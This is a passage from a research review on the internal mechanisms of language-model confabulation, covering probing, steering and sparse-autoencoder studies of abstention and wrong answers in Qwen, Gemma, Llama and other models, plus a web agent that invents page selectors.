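Many question sets in this research combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, so the questions the model gets wrong are largely the ones about recent events. Kazei built ConfabQA to separate recency from error. Of its 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, 143 are about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 488 are about events after it, and 153 are about obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that a small model was likely to miss. One obscure question was who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen confidently named someone else.

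Qwen answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the recent ones. All 147 of its abstentions were on recent questions, and none were on obscure older ones, so Kazei concludes that a recent date triggers abstention in this model, rather than uncertainty.

The questions contain mistakes. An unverified automated check of 400 recent ones flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. A wrong reference answer can cause a correct reply to be labelled a "confabulation", but it cannot cause any answer to be labelled an abstention. Such errors therefore make correctness harder to predict and leave abstention almost unaffected, which biases the results toward the asymmetry that Kazei reports.

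### What the activations add to the wording

Kazei recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. At every layer, the analysis reduced the activations to the 16 combinations that varied most and trained a logistic regression on them, always testing it on questions left out of training. Four other classifiers saw only the question or labels attached to it:

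- a classifier based on which words and pairs of words the question contains, with more weight on rare ones;
- a classifier based on simple measurements, such as the question's length, its capitalised words and any year it mentions;
- the same measurements plus the subject area;
- the same again plus the category (well-known, obscure or recent).

The relevant measure is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus that of the best of these four baselines. In distinguishing abstentions from confabulations in Qwen, the probe reached 89.4% and the best baseline 82.0%, a margin of 7.4 percentage points. The margin rose to 9.6 points on recent questions alone, where the date can't reveal whether the model abstained or confabulated. Picking the best of 29 layers slightly inflates the probe's margin, but when Kazei shuffled the labels in a similar test, the inflation averaged only 0.6 points.

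The margin was 16.3 points in Gemma but 2.2 in Llama, which is within the variation between test batches. Llama abstained on 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, so a question's date is nearly enough to predict whether it abstains, and the probe can add little. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where dates are less predictive, Llama's abstention probe beat the best baseline by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

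By contrast, a probe for whether Qwen's answer would be correct beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points over the whole set and 3.0 on questions from before the cutoff, and it did 2.5 points worse than the baseline on the obscure ones. Kazei argues that this is expected because the model itself determines whether it abstains, so its last state must contain that decision. Correctness depends on whether the answer matches the world, and the model need not represent that match.

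The contrast is less solid than these figures suggest. Much of it comes from the category label, which is a human estimate of how hard the question is. The margins over the word-based classifier alone were 7.7 points for abstention and 6.0 for correctness. When Kazei replaced Qwen's own grades with those of the stricter Gemini grader, the order reversed, with 3.9 points for abstention and 9.8 for correctness. Part of the 9.8 may reflect abstention, since the correctness probe groups abstentions with wrong answers. Still, the evidence that Qwen has no internal signal of correctness depends on the choice of baseline and grader.

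### Pushing the model towards abstention and away from it

To test whether the abstention direction affects the output, Kazei added it to the activations once, after the last layer and just before the first token of the reply. The test used 30 questions on which Qwen had confabulated, 30 on which it had abstained and 30 it had answered correctly. The table gives the results in per cent. The strength of the push is a multiple of the average length of the activation vector, and negative values push away from abstention. An "abstaining opener" is a first token such as "As" or "There".

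| Original reply | Outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | abstaining opener | 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| Confabulation | abstention | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Abstention | abstention | 17 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Abstention | wrong answer | 77 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | abstaining opener | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
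| Correct answer | correct answer | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 57 | 53 |

A strong push towards abstention changed the opening of nearly every confabulated reply, but only 30% of those replies became abstentions. For example, Jacques Audiard directed *Emilia Pérez*, but Qwen originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, its reply began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. At the higher strengths, the push also lost almost half of the correct answers.

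Pushing the other way turned most abstentions into confabulations and left correct answers nearly intact. Kazei takes this to mean that the direction controls how the reply opens but not the knowledge behind it. But the test could hardly have shown anything else for the abstentions, because they all concerned recent events and in most cases the model had no stored fact to retrieve.

Random directions of the same length had much less effect. At −0.3, they left at least 29 of the 30 abstentions in place, while the abstention direction left 12. Between +0.3 and +0.9, they turned at most 13% of the confabulations into abstentions.

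Kazei then forced the reply to begin with "As", without steering the activations. Eleven of the 30 confabulations (37%) became abstentions. Forcing "No" turned 27% into abstentions, and two more answers became correct. Steering therefore seems only to choose the first word, after which the model continues as it would from any text that began that way. Thirty questions are too few to show that the rates are equal, since a result of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but any further effect of steering would have to be modest.

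The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In Gemma, pushes no longer than the activation vector turned 30 to 40% of confabulations into abstentions, compared with 3 to 20% for two random directions. Reaching 87% required a push about six times the vector's length, which is far outside the model's normal range. Llama had confabulated on only 12 recent questions, too few for a clear result.

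### Three directions with the same effect

Kazei used two abstention directions besides the probe's. One was SAE feature 2191, which promotes the token "As", and the other was found by maximising the probability of the abstaining openers. The probe's direction is 81 degrees from the feature and 77 degrees from the optimised direction, and those two are 50 degrees apart. Yet pushing along any one of the three turned roughly 30% of the confabulations into abstentions.

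Two nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect because the first token depends on only a small part of the activations. Suppose the logit for "As" rises by 10 for each unit of movement along the first of two axes and does not depend on the second. A push of length 1 along (1, 0) adds 10. A push of length 1 along (0.16, 0.99), which is 81 degrees away, adds 1.6, so a push about six times as long has the same effect. The gap in Qwen was smaller. The probe's direction needed about twice the dose that the feature did, partly because the rest of the probe's direction promotes other openers, such as "There".

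The probe's direction was the best of the three at distinguishing abstentions from confabulations, but the worst at making the model begin its answer by abstaining. It combines several signs of a coming abstention, including a hedging tone and formal language, most of which never appear as words in the output.

### The search for a feature of confabulation

Feature 2191 was active before every abstention and before 49% of confabulations. Another feature, which responds to hedges about the present moment, was active before 82% of abstentions and only 12% of confabulations. Kazei searched all 32,768 features in the dictionary for one that marks confabulation the way these mark abstention, and found none. The feature that best distinguished confabulations from correct answers responds to award vocabulary. It was active before 22% of the confabulations and 1% of the correct answers, and it is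 most active on questions about old Best Picture winners, which Qwen answers badly. The features that best distinguished confabulations from abstentions related to formatting or attempting an answer, and were also active before correct answers. Kazei therefore concludes that confabulation behaves like "the default attempt pathway missing a fact".

The dictionary leaves out half of the variance, and the search can miss more than that. Alibaba trained the dictionary on the base version of the model, but Kazei studied the chat version. The dictionary also covers only one point, after the last layer, where the activations are about to become the first token. A shared marker of confabulation is least likely to show up there, because a confabulation can begin with any name, while abstentions nearly all begin with the same words. Ferrando and colleagues found the recognition features in Gemma's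 middle layers, and the search did not include any middle layers.

Kazei did intervene in the middle of the network, at layer 18, with the correctness direction, and found no effect that depended on the direction of the push. At the highest strength, pushing either way made 17% of the wrong answers correct and about a fifth of the correct answers wrong. The changes occurred on the same few questions, where the right answer had already been close to being chosen. Kazei notes that this conflicts with an earlier report of successful steering towards truthfulness, which used questions about common misconceptions.

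This result is weak evidence about whether confabulations have a distinct internal signal, because even a model with a perfect internal signal of error would fail this test. A model can always begin with "As of", so one direction is enough to make it do so. To answer correctly, it needs a particular name, and no single direction could supply the right name for thirty different questions.

### The signal of correctness in Llama

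The most serious evidence against the claim that confabulations are unmarked comes from the same study. On PopQA and TriviaQA, the correctness probe in Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 in Qwen3-1.7B. Llama abstains much more often, so the probe might have been detecting abstentions, but its margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei removed them and compared only correct answers with wrong ones. In Llama, a probe trained on one question set also worked on the others, keeping 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In Qwen and Gemma, transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common outcome.

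In Llama, the activations before a confabulation differ from those before a correct answer. The PopQA comparison used only 102 answers of each kind, from a single run graded by the small Qwen model, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

Kazei attributes the difference between the models to their training, because Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Results from larger models complicate this explanation. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained correctness probes on questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The AUROC was 0.59 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-14B. These scores are not margins over what the wording alone predicts, and the intervals around them are wide, but they suggest that a correctness signal can emerge as Qwen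 models grow, which a comparison that stops at 4 billion parameters would miss.

Other results from Wagner support the view that a wrong answer is an ordinary answer. The study trained a probe to tell correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones, leaving out the answerable questions that the model got wrong, and then checked where these wrongly answered questions fell. In all five models, they lay 71% to 85% of the way from the average unanswerable question to the average correctly answered one. The probe separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but from correctly answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

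Part of this pattern comes from the wording of the questions. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a classifier that saw only the words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.87. Wrongly answered questions come from the same sources as correctly answered ones, so the two groups would be worded similarly whatever the model did. Wagner also tested CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, a classifier that saw only the words reached an AUROC of 0.59, and the probe reached 0.69 to 0.73. The models seem to represent whether a question has an answer, but far less clearly than the SelfAware results alone would lead one to think.

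### False answers that use the ordinary recall process

If fabrication is ordinary answering, some false answers should pass through the same steps as true ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by measuring how much each answer depends on the name in the question. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata into sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and gave them to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They then blocked attention to the name and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the distribution over next tokens before the block, *Q* the distribution after it and *M* their average, then

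JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero if the block changes nothing. If the probability of "Chicago" fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and a single other city took up the difference, the divergence would be about 0.28, using logarithms to base 2.

Cheang and colleagues called a false answer "associated" if blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. Their example of an associated error is that Obama was born in Chicago, since the model has learned a strong link between the two, though not one of birthplace. Their example of an unassociated error is that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, a guess that hardly depends on her name. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

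Associated errors and correct answers looked very similar inside the model. The same layers mattered for both, and about as much information passed from the name to the final position. A probe on the final token's activations separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.69 in Llama and 0.63 in Mistral, and the answer's probability separated them no better than guessing. The same kind of probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral.

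Some of this similarity follows from how the errors were defined. Cheang and colleagues sorted them by their dependence on attention to the name, so associated errors were bound to show a strong flow of information from it. They acknowledge this and offer a second test as independent evidence. In that test, corrupting the activations at the name also affects correct answers and associated errors alike. The test is only partly independent, because attention carries those activations to the final position. The probe results are better evidence, since the sorting did not guarantee that associated errors would be hard to distinguish from correct answers.

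Unassociated errors do differ internally from other answers, but the difference seems to reflect missing information. Less information from the name reaches the final position, so the activations there stay closer to what the rest of the sentence would produce. By layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between the activations for two unassociated errors was still about 0.5, while for correct answers and associated errors it had fallen to about 0.2. This fits the additive account of recall, since "was born in the city of" still favours a city when the name contributes little.

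The distinction also helps explain why probes detect errors well in some studies and badly in others. Unassociated errors made up 94% of answers about the least popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. A question set full of obscure names will therefore make errors look easy to detect. Qwen's choice of Adenauer as chancellor in 1969 looks like an associated error, although Kazei did not run the test that would confirm this.

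Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to abstain. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, along with 1,000 correct answers to preserve, it abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors, but also on 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. It treated associated errors much like correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised abstention on new associated errors to only 33%. All of these prompts were single sentences to complete, so it is unclear whether the same would hold for errors deep in a long answer.

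### Whether a model answers or abstains by default

The view that fabrication is ordinary answering needs an account of why the model doesn't abstain. Lindsey and colleagues described a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model abstain by default, so that it confabulates when something wrongly switches abstention off. Kazei believes that Gemma 2 works the same way, but that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only when a cue such as a recent date prompts it to. If so, Qwen could confabulate without anything wrongly switching abstention off.

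"Default" can mean what a model usually does when it lacks a fact, which abstention rates measure. It can also mean what the model does when no internal signal pushes it either way, which only interventions can reveal. Kazei's figures are mostly about the usual behaviour. The table's first column gives abstentions as a share of the recent questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and the others as a share of all questions.

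| Model | Recent questions not answered correctly | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 5 cases or fewer | 5 cases or fewer |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 62.9% | 31.5% |

Llama clearly tends to abstain and Qwen to answer. Gemma is harder to classify, but the evidence puts it closer to Qwen than to Haiku. It failed on about four-fifths of the PopQA questions and almost never abstained, which is hard to reconcile with abstaining by default. Its larger sibling, Gemma-2-9B, also rarely abstained in KGHaluBench. The PopQA names are real, and Gemma may have recognised enough of them to switch abstention off. But in the interventions by Ferrando and colleagues, the unknown-entity direction affected abstention strongly and the known-entity direction affected it weakly. Like the low abstention rates, this would be expected if Gemma answered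 unless a sign of unfamiliarity stopped it.

There is no causal evidence yet that Qwen answers by default. Both Qwen and Haiku have abstention features, so finding them in Qwen doesn't show which behaviour is the default. The absence of a confabulation feature doesn't show this either, because in Haiku, too, the features that permit an answer should be active whether the answer is true or false. Haiku abstains by default because the chat format itself activates its "can't answer" features. To show that Qwen instead answers by default, researchers would have to trace what activates feature 2191. Kazei's interventions can't reveal that because they come after the last layer.

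### Whether post-training sets the default

Kazei suggests that the default comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives this some support by describing a procedure for reducing confabulation. Meta samples Llama 3's answers to a question about a piece of text from the pre-training data. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which is used as the training example. The stated aim is for the model to answer only questions it has knowledge about. This training would produce a habit of abstaining and encourage an internal signal of what the model knows, which is what Kazei found in Llama 3.2 3B. But Llama 3.2 3B came out after the report, so its training may have differed.

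According to Kazei, the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable, but that is not quite right for Gemma. Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), says that the post-training data included examples that encourage hedging and refusals to reduce hallucinations, and that these improved the model's scores for factual accuracy. Yet Gemma 2 2B hardly abstained on PopQA, so examples of abstention are evidently not enough to make a model abstain by default. It may matter that Meta chose its examples by testing what the model itself got wrong, though the two companies' training methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

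Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, which tested 16 models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and larger members of the Qwen3 family. They wanted to measure how well a model chooses when to abstain, separately from how often it abstains. They first let each model answer or abstain, then made it answer the questions it had abstained on. From the two runs, they estimated the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong.

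The model's family predicted this score better than any other factor, including its size. That fits Kazei's finding that Qwen3-4B abstained on 1.6% of PopQA questions, about as rarely as the smaller Qwen. But models in a family usually share pre-training data and architecture as well as post-training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

Pan and colleagues also found that instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation, changed how often a model abstained far more than they changed the score. A model's usual behaviour can therefore shift without any change to its weights, so Llama's high rate and Qwen's low one are not fixed properties of the networks. The ability to rank questions by difficulty seems more stable and is more likely to reflect what a model learned in training.

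All of this evidence compares models that differ in many ways. A more direct test would give two copies of one base model the same chat training, then put only one of them through a procedure like Meta's. If post-training sets the default, the copies should differ in how often they abstain and in what activates their abstention features. Comparing correctness probes trained on each copy would also show whether abstention training creates the signal found in Llama or uses one the base model already had.

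## The view that there are several mechanisms

Cheang and colleagues' associated and unassociated errors look alike to a reader, but when they trained Llama to abstain on the unassociated kind, the training carried over poorly to the other. Some researchers suspect that this is typical, and that "confabulation" covers unrelated failures that look alike from the outside. The model may never have stored the fact, may have stored it but selected something else, or may have failed to use an answer in its prompt. If they are right, a search for one mechanism across a mixture of errors may identify whichever failure is most common in the question set.

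### Two definitions that select different errors

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for arbitrary wrong answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it only for confident answers that stay wrong however the researcher paraphrases the question, changes the instructions or samples tokens, without retraining the model or giving it more information. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology. For example, people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

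Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times who directed *Three Colors: Blue*, varying the wording slightly and changing the random seed, and the first answer is wrong. The two definitions classify the possible results differently.

| The ten answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jeunet every time | not a confabulation | confabulation |
| Ten different wrong directors | confabulation | confabulation |
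| Eight different wrong directors, Kieślowski twice | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| Nine different wrong directors, "I'm not sure" once | confabulation | expressed uncertainty |

The two definitions agree only when the model keeps inventing new names. Farquhar and colleagues' definition excludes the model that credits Jeunet every time, perhaps because it learned something false, and Kim and colleagues exclude every error that the model could have avoided under another wording. Gao and colleagues kept questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, so they studied cases close to Kim's confabulations. Kazei asked each question once, so the 402 confabulations from Qwen3-1.7B could include every pattern in the table. If H-neurons and Kazei's probes identify different things, one reason may be that the two studies used different kinds of error.

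Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

### Errors that survive rewording

To test whether the distinction matters in practice, Kim and colleagues put questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They combined up to 30 paraphrases of each question with three instructions and five sampling settings, for up to 450 conditions. Ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. In a second version, they also told the model it could say "I don't know" if uncertain.

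They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions only. The table shows, in per cent, each type's share of the errors and the average results of the seven methods that rely on some measure of the model's uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | 36 | 62 | 2 |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" invited | 4 | 64 | 32 |
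| Missed by detectors | 34.2 | 35.6 | 22.9 |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" invited | 50.4 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Corrected once detected | 3.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Corrected once detected, "I don't know" invited | 2.2 | 30.4 | 0.4 |

The detection figures varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, so the gap between 50.4 and 35.9 is uncertain. The gap in correction is much clearer. Only methods that supply outside information corrected a sizeable share of confabulations, about 20%. Among the uncertainty signals, those read from the model's internal states detected confabulations best, and they detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions.

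One extra instruction removed about nine in ten of the confabulations from that category. A single expression of doubt under any condition is enough to relabel a question, so the models may still have answered most versions of it confidently. But a category that shrinks this much when the model is allowed to abstain seems unlikely to correspond to a single fault in recall.

The difference in correction is also less informative than it looks. A model that failed a question under several hundred conditions will probably fail it under one more. This is true even without leakage, which Kim and colleagues rule out because the methods were never given the paraphrases. Some semantic illusions may also be lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Rewording usually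 failed to correct the typical semantic illusion, with a median of 17% of variants answered correctly in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

These figures also fit a single process with facts stored at different strengths. The model would never recall a very weakly stored fact, and would recall a slightly stronger one under one paraphrase in six. Kim and colleagues describe their labels as diagnostics that depend on the conditions tested, not as properties of the model. Testing more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but not the reverse. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to show that the mechanisms are separate.

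### Too little retrieved, or the wrong thing selected

In an early study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) started from the two-stage account of recall and reasoned that either stage, enrichment or extraction, could fail. They tested this on about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is", using the chat version of Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and two older models, Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They took the most probable capitalised token as each model's answer, so the models could not abstain.

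They used the logit lens to test whether the right answer had appeared during enrichment. This method multiplies an intermediate output by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final state, to show which tokens it favours. They applied it to every MLP output at the last token of the name and recorded the true answer's best rank in any layer. If the answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the first 320 tokens in Llama-2), they called the error an enrichment hallucination. If it did, they called the error an extraction hallucination, since the answer had apparently been available and the model had then output a different one.

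| Model | Questions answered correctly | Enrichment errors, share of all errors | Extraction errors, share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Enrichment errors also tended to involve obscure subjects and nonsensical answers. In extraction errors, the subject was often more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one. Cheang and colleagues later reached a similar division by measuring how much an answer depends on the subject's name, and the agreement between two different methods is some evidence for it.

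The exact shares are less reliable. A token with a random rank would enter the top 1% in any one layer only 1% of the time. But Llama-2 has 32 layers, and if their rankings were independent, the token would enter the top 1% in at least one of them more than a quarter of the time. Common answers would do so even more often, since the name of almost any country might raise the ranks of well-known cities. In some "extraction" errors, therefore, the model may never have retrieved the fact.

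Yu and colleagues also tested the two causes by intervention. They added random noise to the name, kept the noise that shifted the model towards the true answer, and exchanged single MLP and attention outputs between the noisy run and the original one. Early MLP sublayers had the largest effects on enrichment errors, and later attention sublayers had the largest effects on extraction errors. But random noise can't supply a fact that the model lacks. It presumably helped the true answer by weakening the false one, so the test identifies the parts that carried the false answer but doesn't show that those parts lacked the true one.

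### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated the cases by behaviour first and looked inside afterwards. They gave Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each preceded by three correct examples, and collected six answers per question. If none of the six was right, they counted the model as ignorant. If all six were right, they counted it as knowing the answer, and they discarded everything in between. They then repeated the questions that the model knew in four other settings:

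- an instruction to give entirely factual and precise answers;
- a request for help in the voice of an invented character;
- a story with spelling mistakes about two students, Alice and Bob, in which Bob is the weaker student, gives the answers and needs only half marks to pass;
- three questions with false answers, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H, placed before the real question.

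The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they were able to answer correctly, depending on the model, the dataset and the setting. The false examples caused the most errors, but under the plain instruction to be factual, the models still made errors on 4% to 5% of these questions from TriviaQA and 8% to 12% of those from Natural Questions. Under that instruction, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

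These "known" questions are a stricter group than Kim and colleagues' "accessible" ones. If Llama answers a question correctly 13% of the time, there is about a 43% chance that all six of its answers will be wrong, and the question would then count as ignorance. Otherwise it would almost certainly drop out of the study. The same question can therefore count in one paper as knowledge that the model failed to use and in the other as missing knowledge.

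Simhi and colleagues next added a sentence asking for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of errors despite knowledge, but only 1% to 3% of errors from ignorance. They conclude that the two kinds of error need different remedies, which seems right as practical advice, since no prompt can supply a fact the model lacks. The result is weaker evidence about causes, because they had selected the errors despite knowledge for being avoidable under another prompt. Oddly, the new sentence also corrected 17% to 34% of the errors that had arisen under an almost identical request for accuracy. Perhaps the right and wrong answers were almost equally likely in those cases, and any change of wording could change which one the model gave.

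The internal evidence comes from a linear classifier trained on activations at the last token of the answer to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Guessing would give 33%. The classifier reached about 50% in the three milder settings and 60% to 70% after false examples. But a classifier could score 67% just by recognising every error from ignorance, perhaps because the subjects were obscure, and guessing between the other two classes.

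A separate test gives better evidence that errors a model makes despite knowing the answer have a distinct internal pattern. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish these errors from correct answers in the setting with false examples, then applied it to the Alice and Bob story. It was about 5 points less accurate at layer 15 than a classifier trained on the story itself, but stayed above chance. These errors therefore have something in common across prompts, even though a model fails on considerably different questions from one prompt to the next.

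### False answers given with high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models are often certain when they make errors despite knowledge, which suggests that these errors are not all near-ties between two answers. They again selected questions that a model reliably answers correctly, then asked them after either the Alice and Bob story or a message from a child who wants help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from false ones, using equal numbers of each.

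Between 10% and 40% of the false answers were above the threshold. In the base version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of the false answers after the child's message had a first token with a probability of at least 0.5. In the chat version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The pattern also appeared in Llama and Gemma models, including Gemma-2-27B.

Any threshold on an imperfect measure will put some false answers on the wrong side, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors in both settings. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either. If each setting produced 100 high-certainty errors and 43 were on the same questions, the similarity would be 43/157, or about 27%. They found roughly that for Llama on TriviaQA with token probability, compared with 3.6% for random selections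 of its errors. The smallest difference for Llama was on Natural Questions with semantic entropy, where the similarity was 7.1%, compared with 3.0% for random selections.

This makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't yet establish a separate mechanism, because a model's certainty about a question may be similar under both prompts. A further problem is that the Alice and Bob story describes Bob as the weaker student, so a model that continues the text well might give a wrong answer for him. The child's message contains no such hint, so the errors that follow it are stronger evidence. They weaken any account in which the model invents answers only when it lacks the fact. They are also hard to reconcile with the recognition account, since the model has the fact here and the familiarity signal would be correct.

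### Answers that ignore what the prompt supplies

A model can also contradict information in its prompt. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and the model answers from them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) summarises its explanation: contributions from MLP sublayers overshadow those from attention heads in the residual stream, and damping certain MLP sublayers while amplifying attention heads reduces the errors. On the standard account of recall, this would mean that information stored in the model outweighs information in the prompt.

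A language model can contradict a true document or, as in the FaithEval test, adopt a document's false claims. An intervention that strengthens the document's influence should reduce the first error and increase the second. Nobody seems to have tested the same intervention on both, but if the prediction holds, it would be hard to describe the two errors as one malfunction.

Aghzal and colleagues tried the same type of intervention on an agent that browses the web. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carried out tasks on live websites, such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the used-car site CarMax. At each step the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the model had to choose one and copy its selector, the string that identifies a page element. On CarMax it tried to type into a search box that was not in the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". Across 300 episodes,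 32.6% of its 2,071 actions referred to elements that were not in the list, even though the prompt contained every valid option. The model seemed to have settled on a plan, such as searching, and written the selector that such a plan would usually need.

#### Why no component could be held responsible

Aghzal and colleagues first tried to turn valid actions into invented ones by disturbing single parts of the model. They multiplied the output of each MLP sublayer by ten and, separately, added noise to each attention head. Disturbing most parts had little effect on whether the model chose a valid token. When an action did become invalid, the disturbance had usually damaged the model without reproducing the natural error. For example, amplifying the MLP sublayer in layer 15 produced a meaningless string of letters and zeros, whereas a natural error reads like "Search make, model, or keyword".

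They then followed *ReDeEP* in changing several parts at once. The best combination tripled the output of all heads in layer 22 and halved that of the MLP sublayers in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Choosing the ten heads that had seemed most important in the earlier tests did no better, and adding the heads of layer 27 spoiled 27.6% of the valid actions. This finding differs sharply from the summary of *ReDeEP*, but the tasks, and perhaps the models, differ too. It therefore shows only that the document-based account does not carry over to this agent.

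#### Why no part of the input could be held responsible

For the cases in which the invented selector began with "Search", the researchers added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The average probability of "Search" was 0.33 when they added noise to the list of actions, compared with 0.67 to 0.68 for the task description and the start of the selector. The list clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of a list leads the model to ignore it. A researcher who studies recall can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and watch the answer change from Paris to Rome, but there is no such obvious replacement for a list of page elements.

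The relevant input also varied from step to step. When the agent had used the same selector earlier in the episode, it could copy the selector from its own history, and noise in the list often did not change the choice. This was true of about half of the valid steps.

Finally, they tried to construct pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, as activation patching requires. They took steps on which the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list, and ran the step again. The agent invented an action in the altered run, as expected, in only 38% of these pairs. In the rest, it presumably found another valid option. The runs also diverged by the next step, where the agent chose the same action in only 28% of pairs and the pages it had reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rules out comparisons over whole episodes, but the 38% that worked could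 be useful at the first step, where the prompts differ by only one entry.

Other methods gave mixed results. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering at the start of the selector corrected 85% of invented actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones, though the reported percentages suggest that this test included only 41 invented actions. When the researchers presented the options as a numbered list instead of JSON, the same steering corrected 58%. The sparse autoencoder features that best distinguished invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated tokens, possibly because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text.

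Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the failure is distributed over many components and positions. Their results don't show whether it has several mechanisms or a single one that is widely spread. The agent's varying use of its history suggests several, though they observed it in valid steps. The success of one steering direction is some evidence for a single mechanism, because it suggests that many of the errors pass through a common state before the agent writes the selector.

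### A claimed layer of no return

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues argue that false answers arise from competition between a fast pathway, which relies on familiar associations, and a slower one, which uses the context. They say the error becomes irreversible at a certain "commitment layer". In their example, a prompt mentions seeing a bass at a concert and asks whether it is a fish, and OLMo 2, an open model, answers yes.

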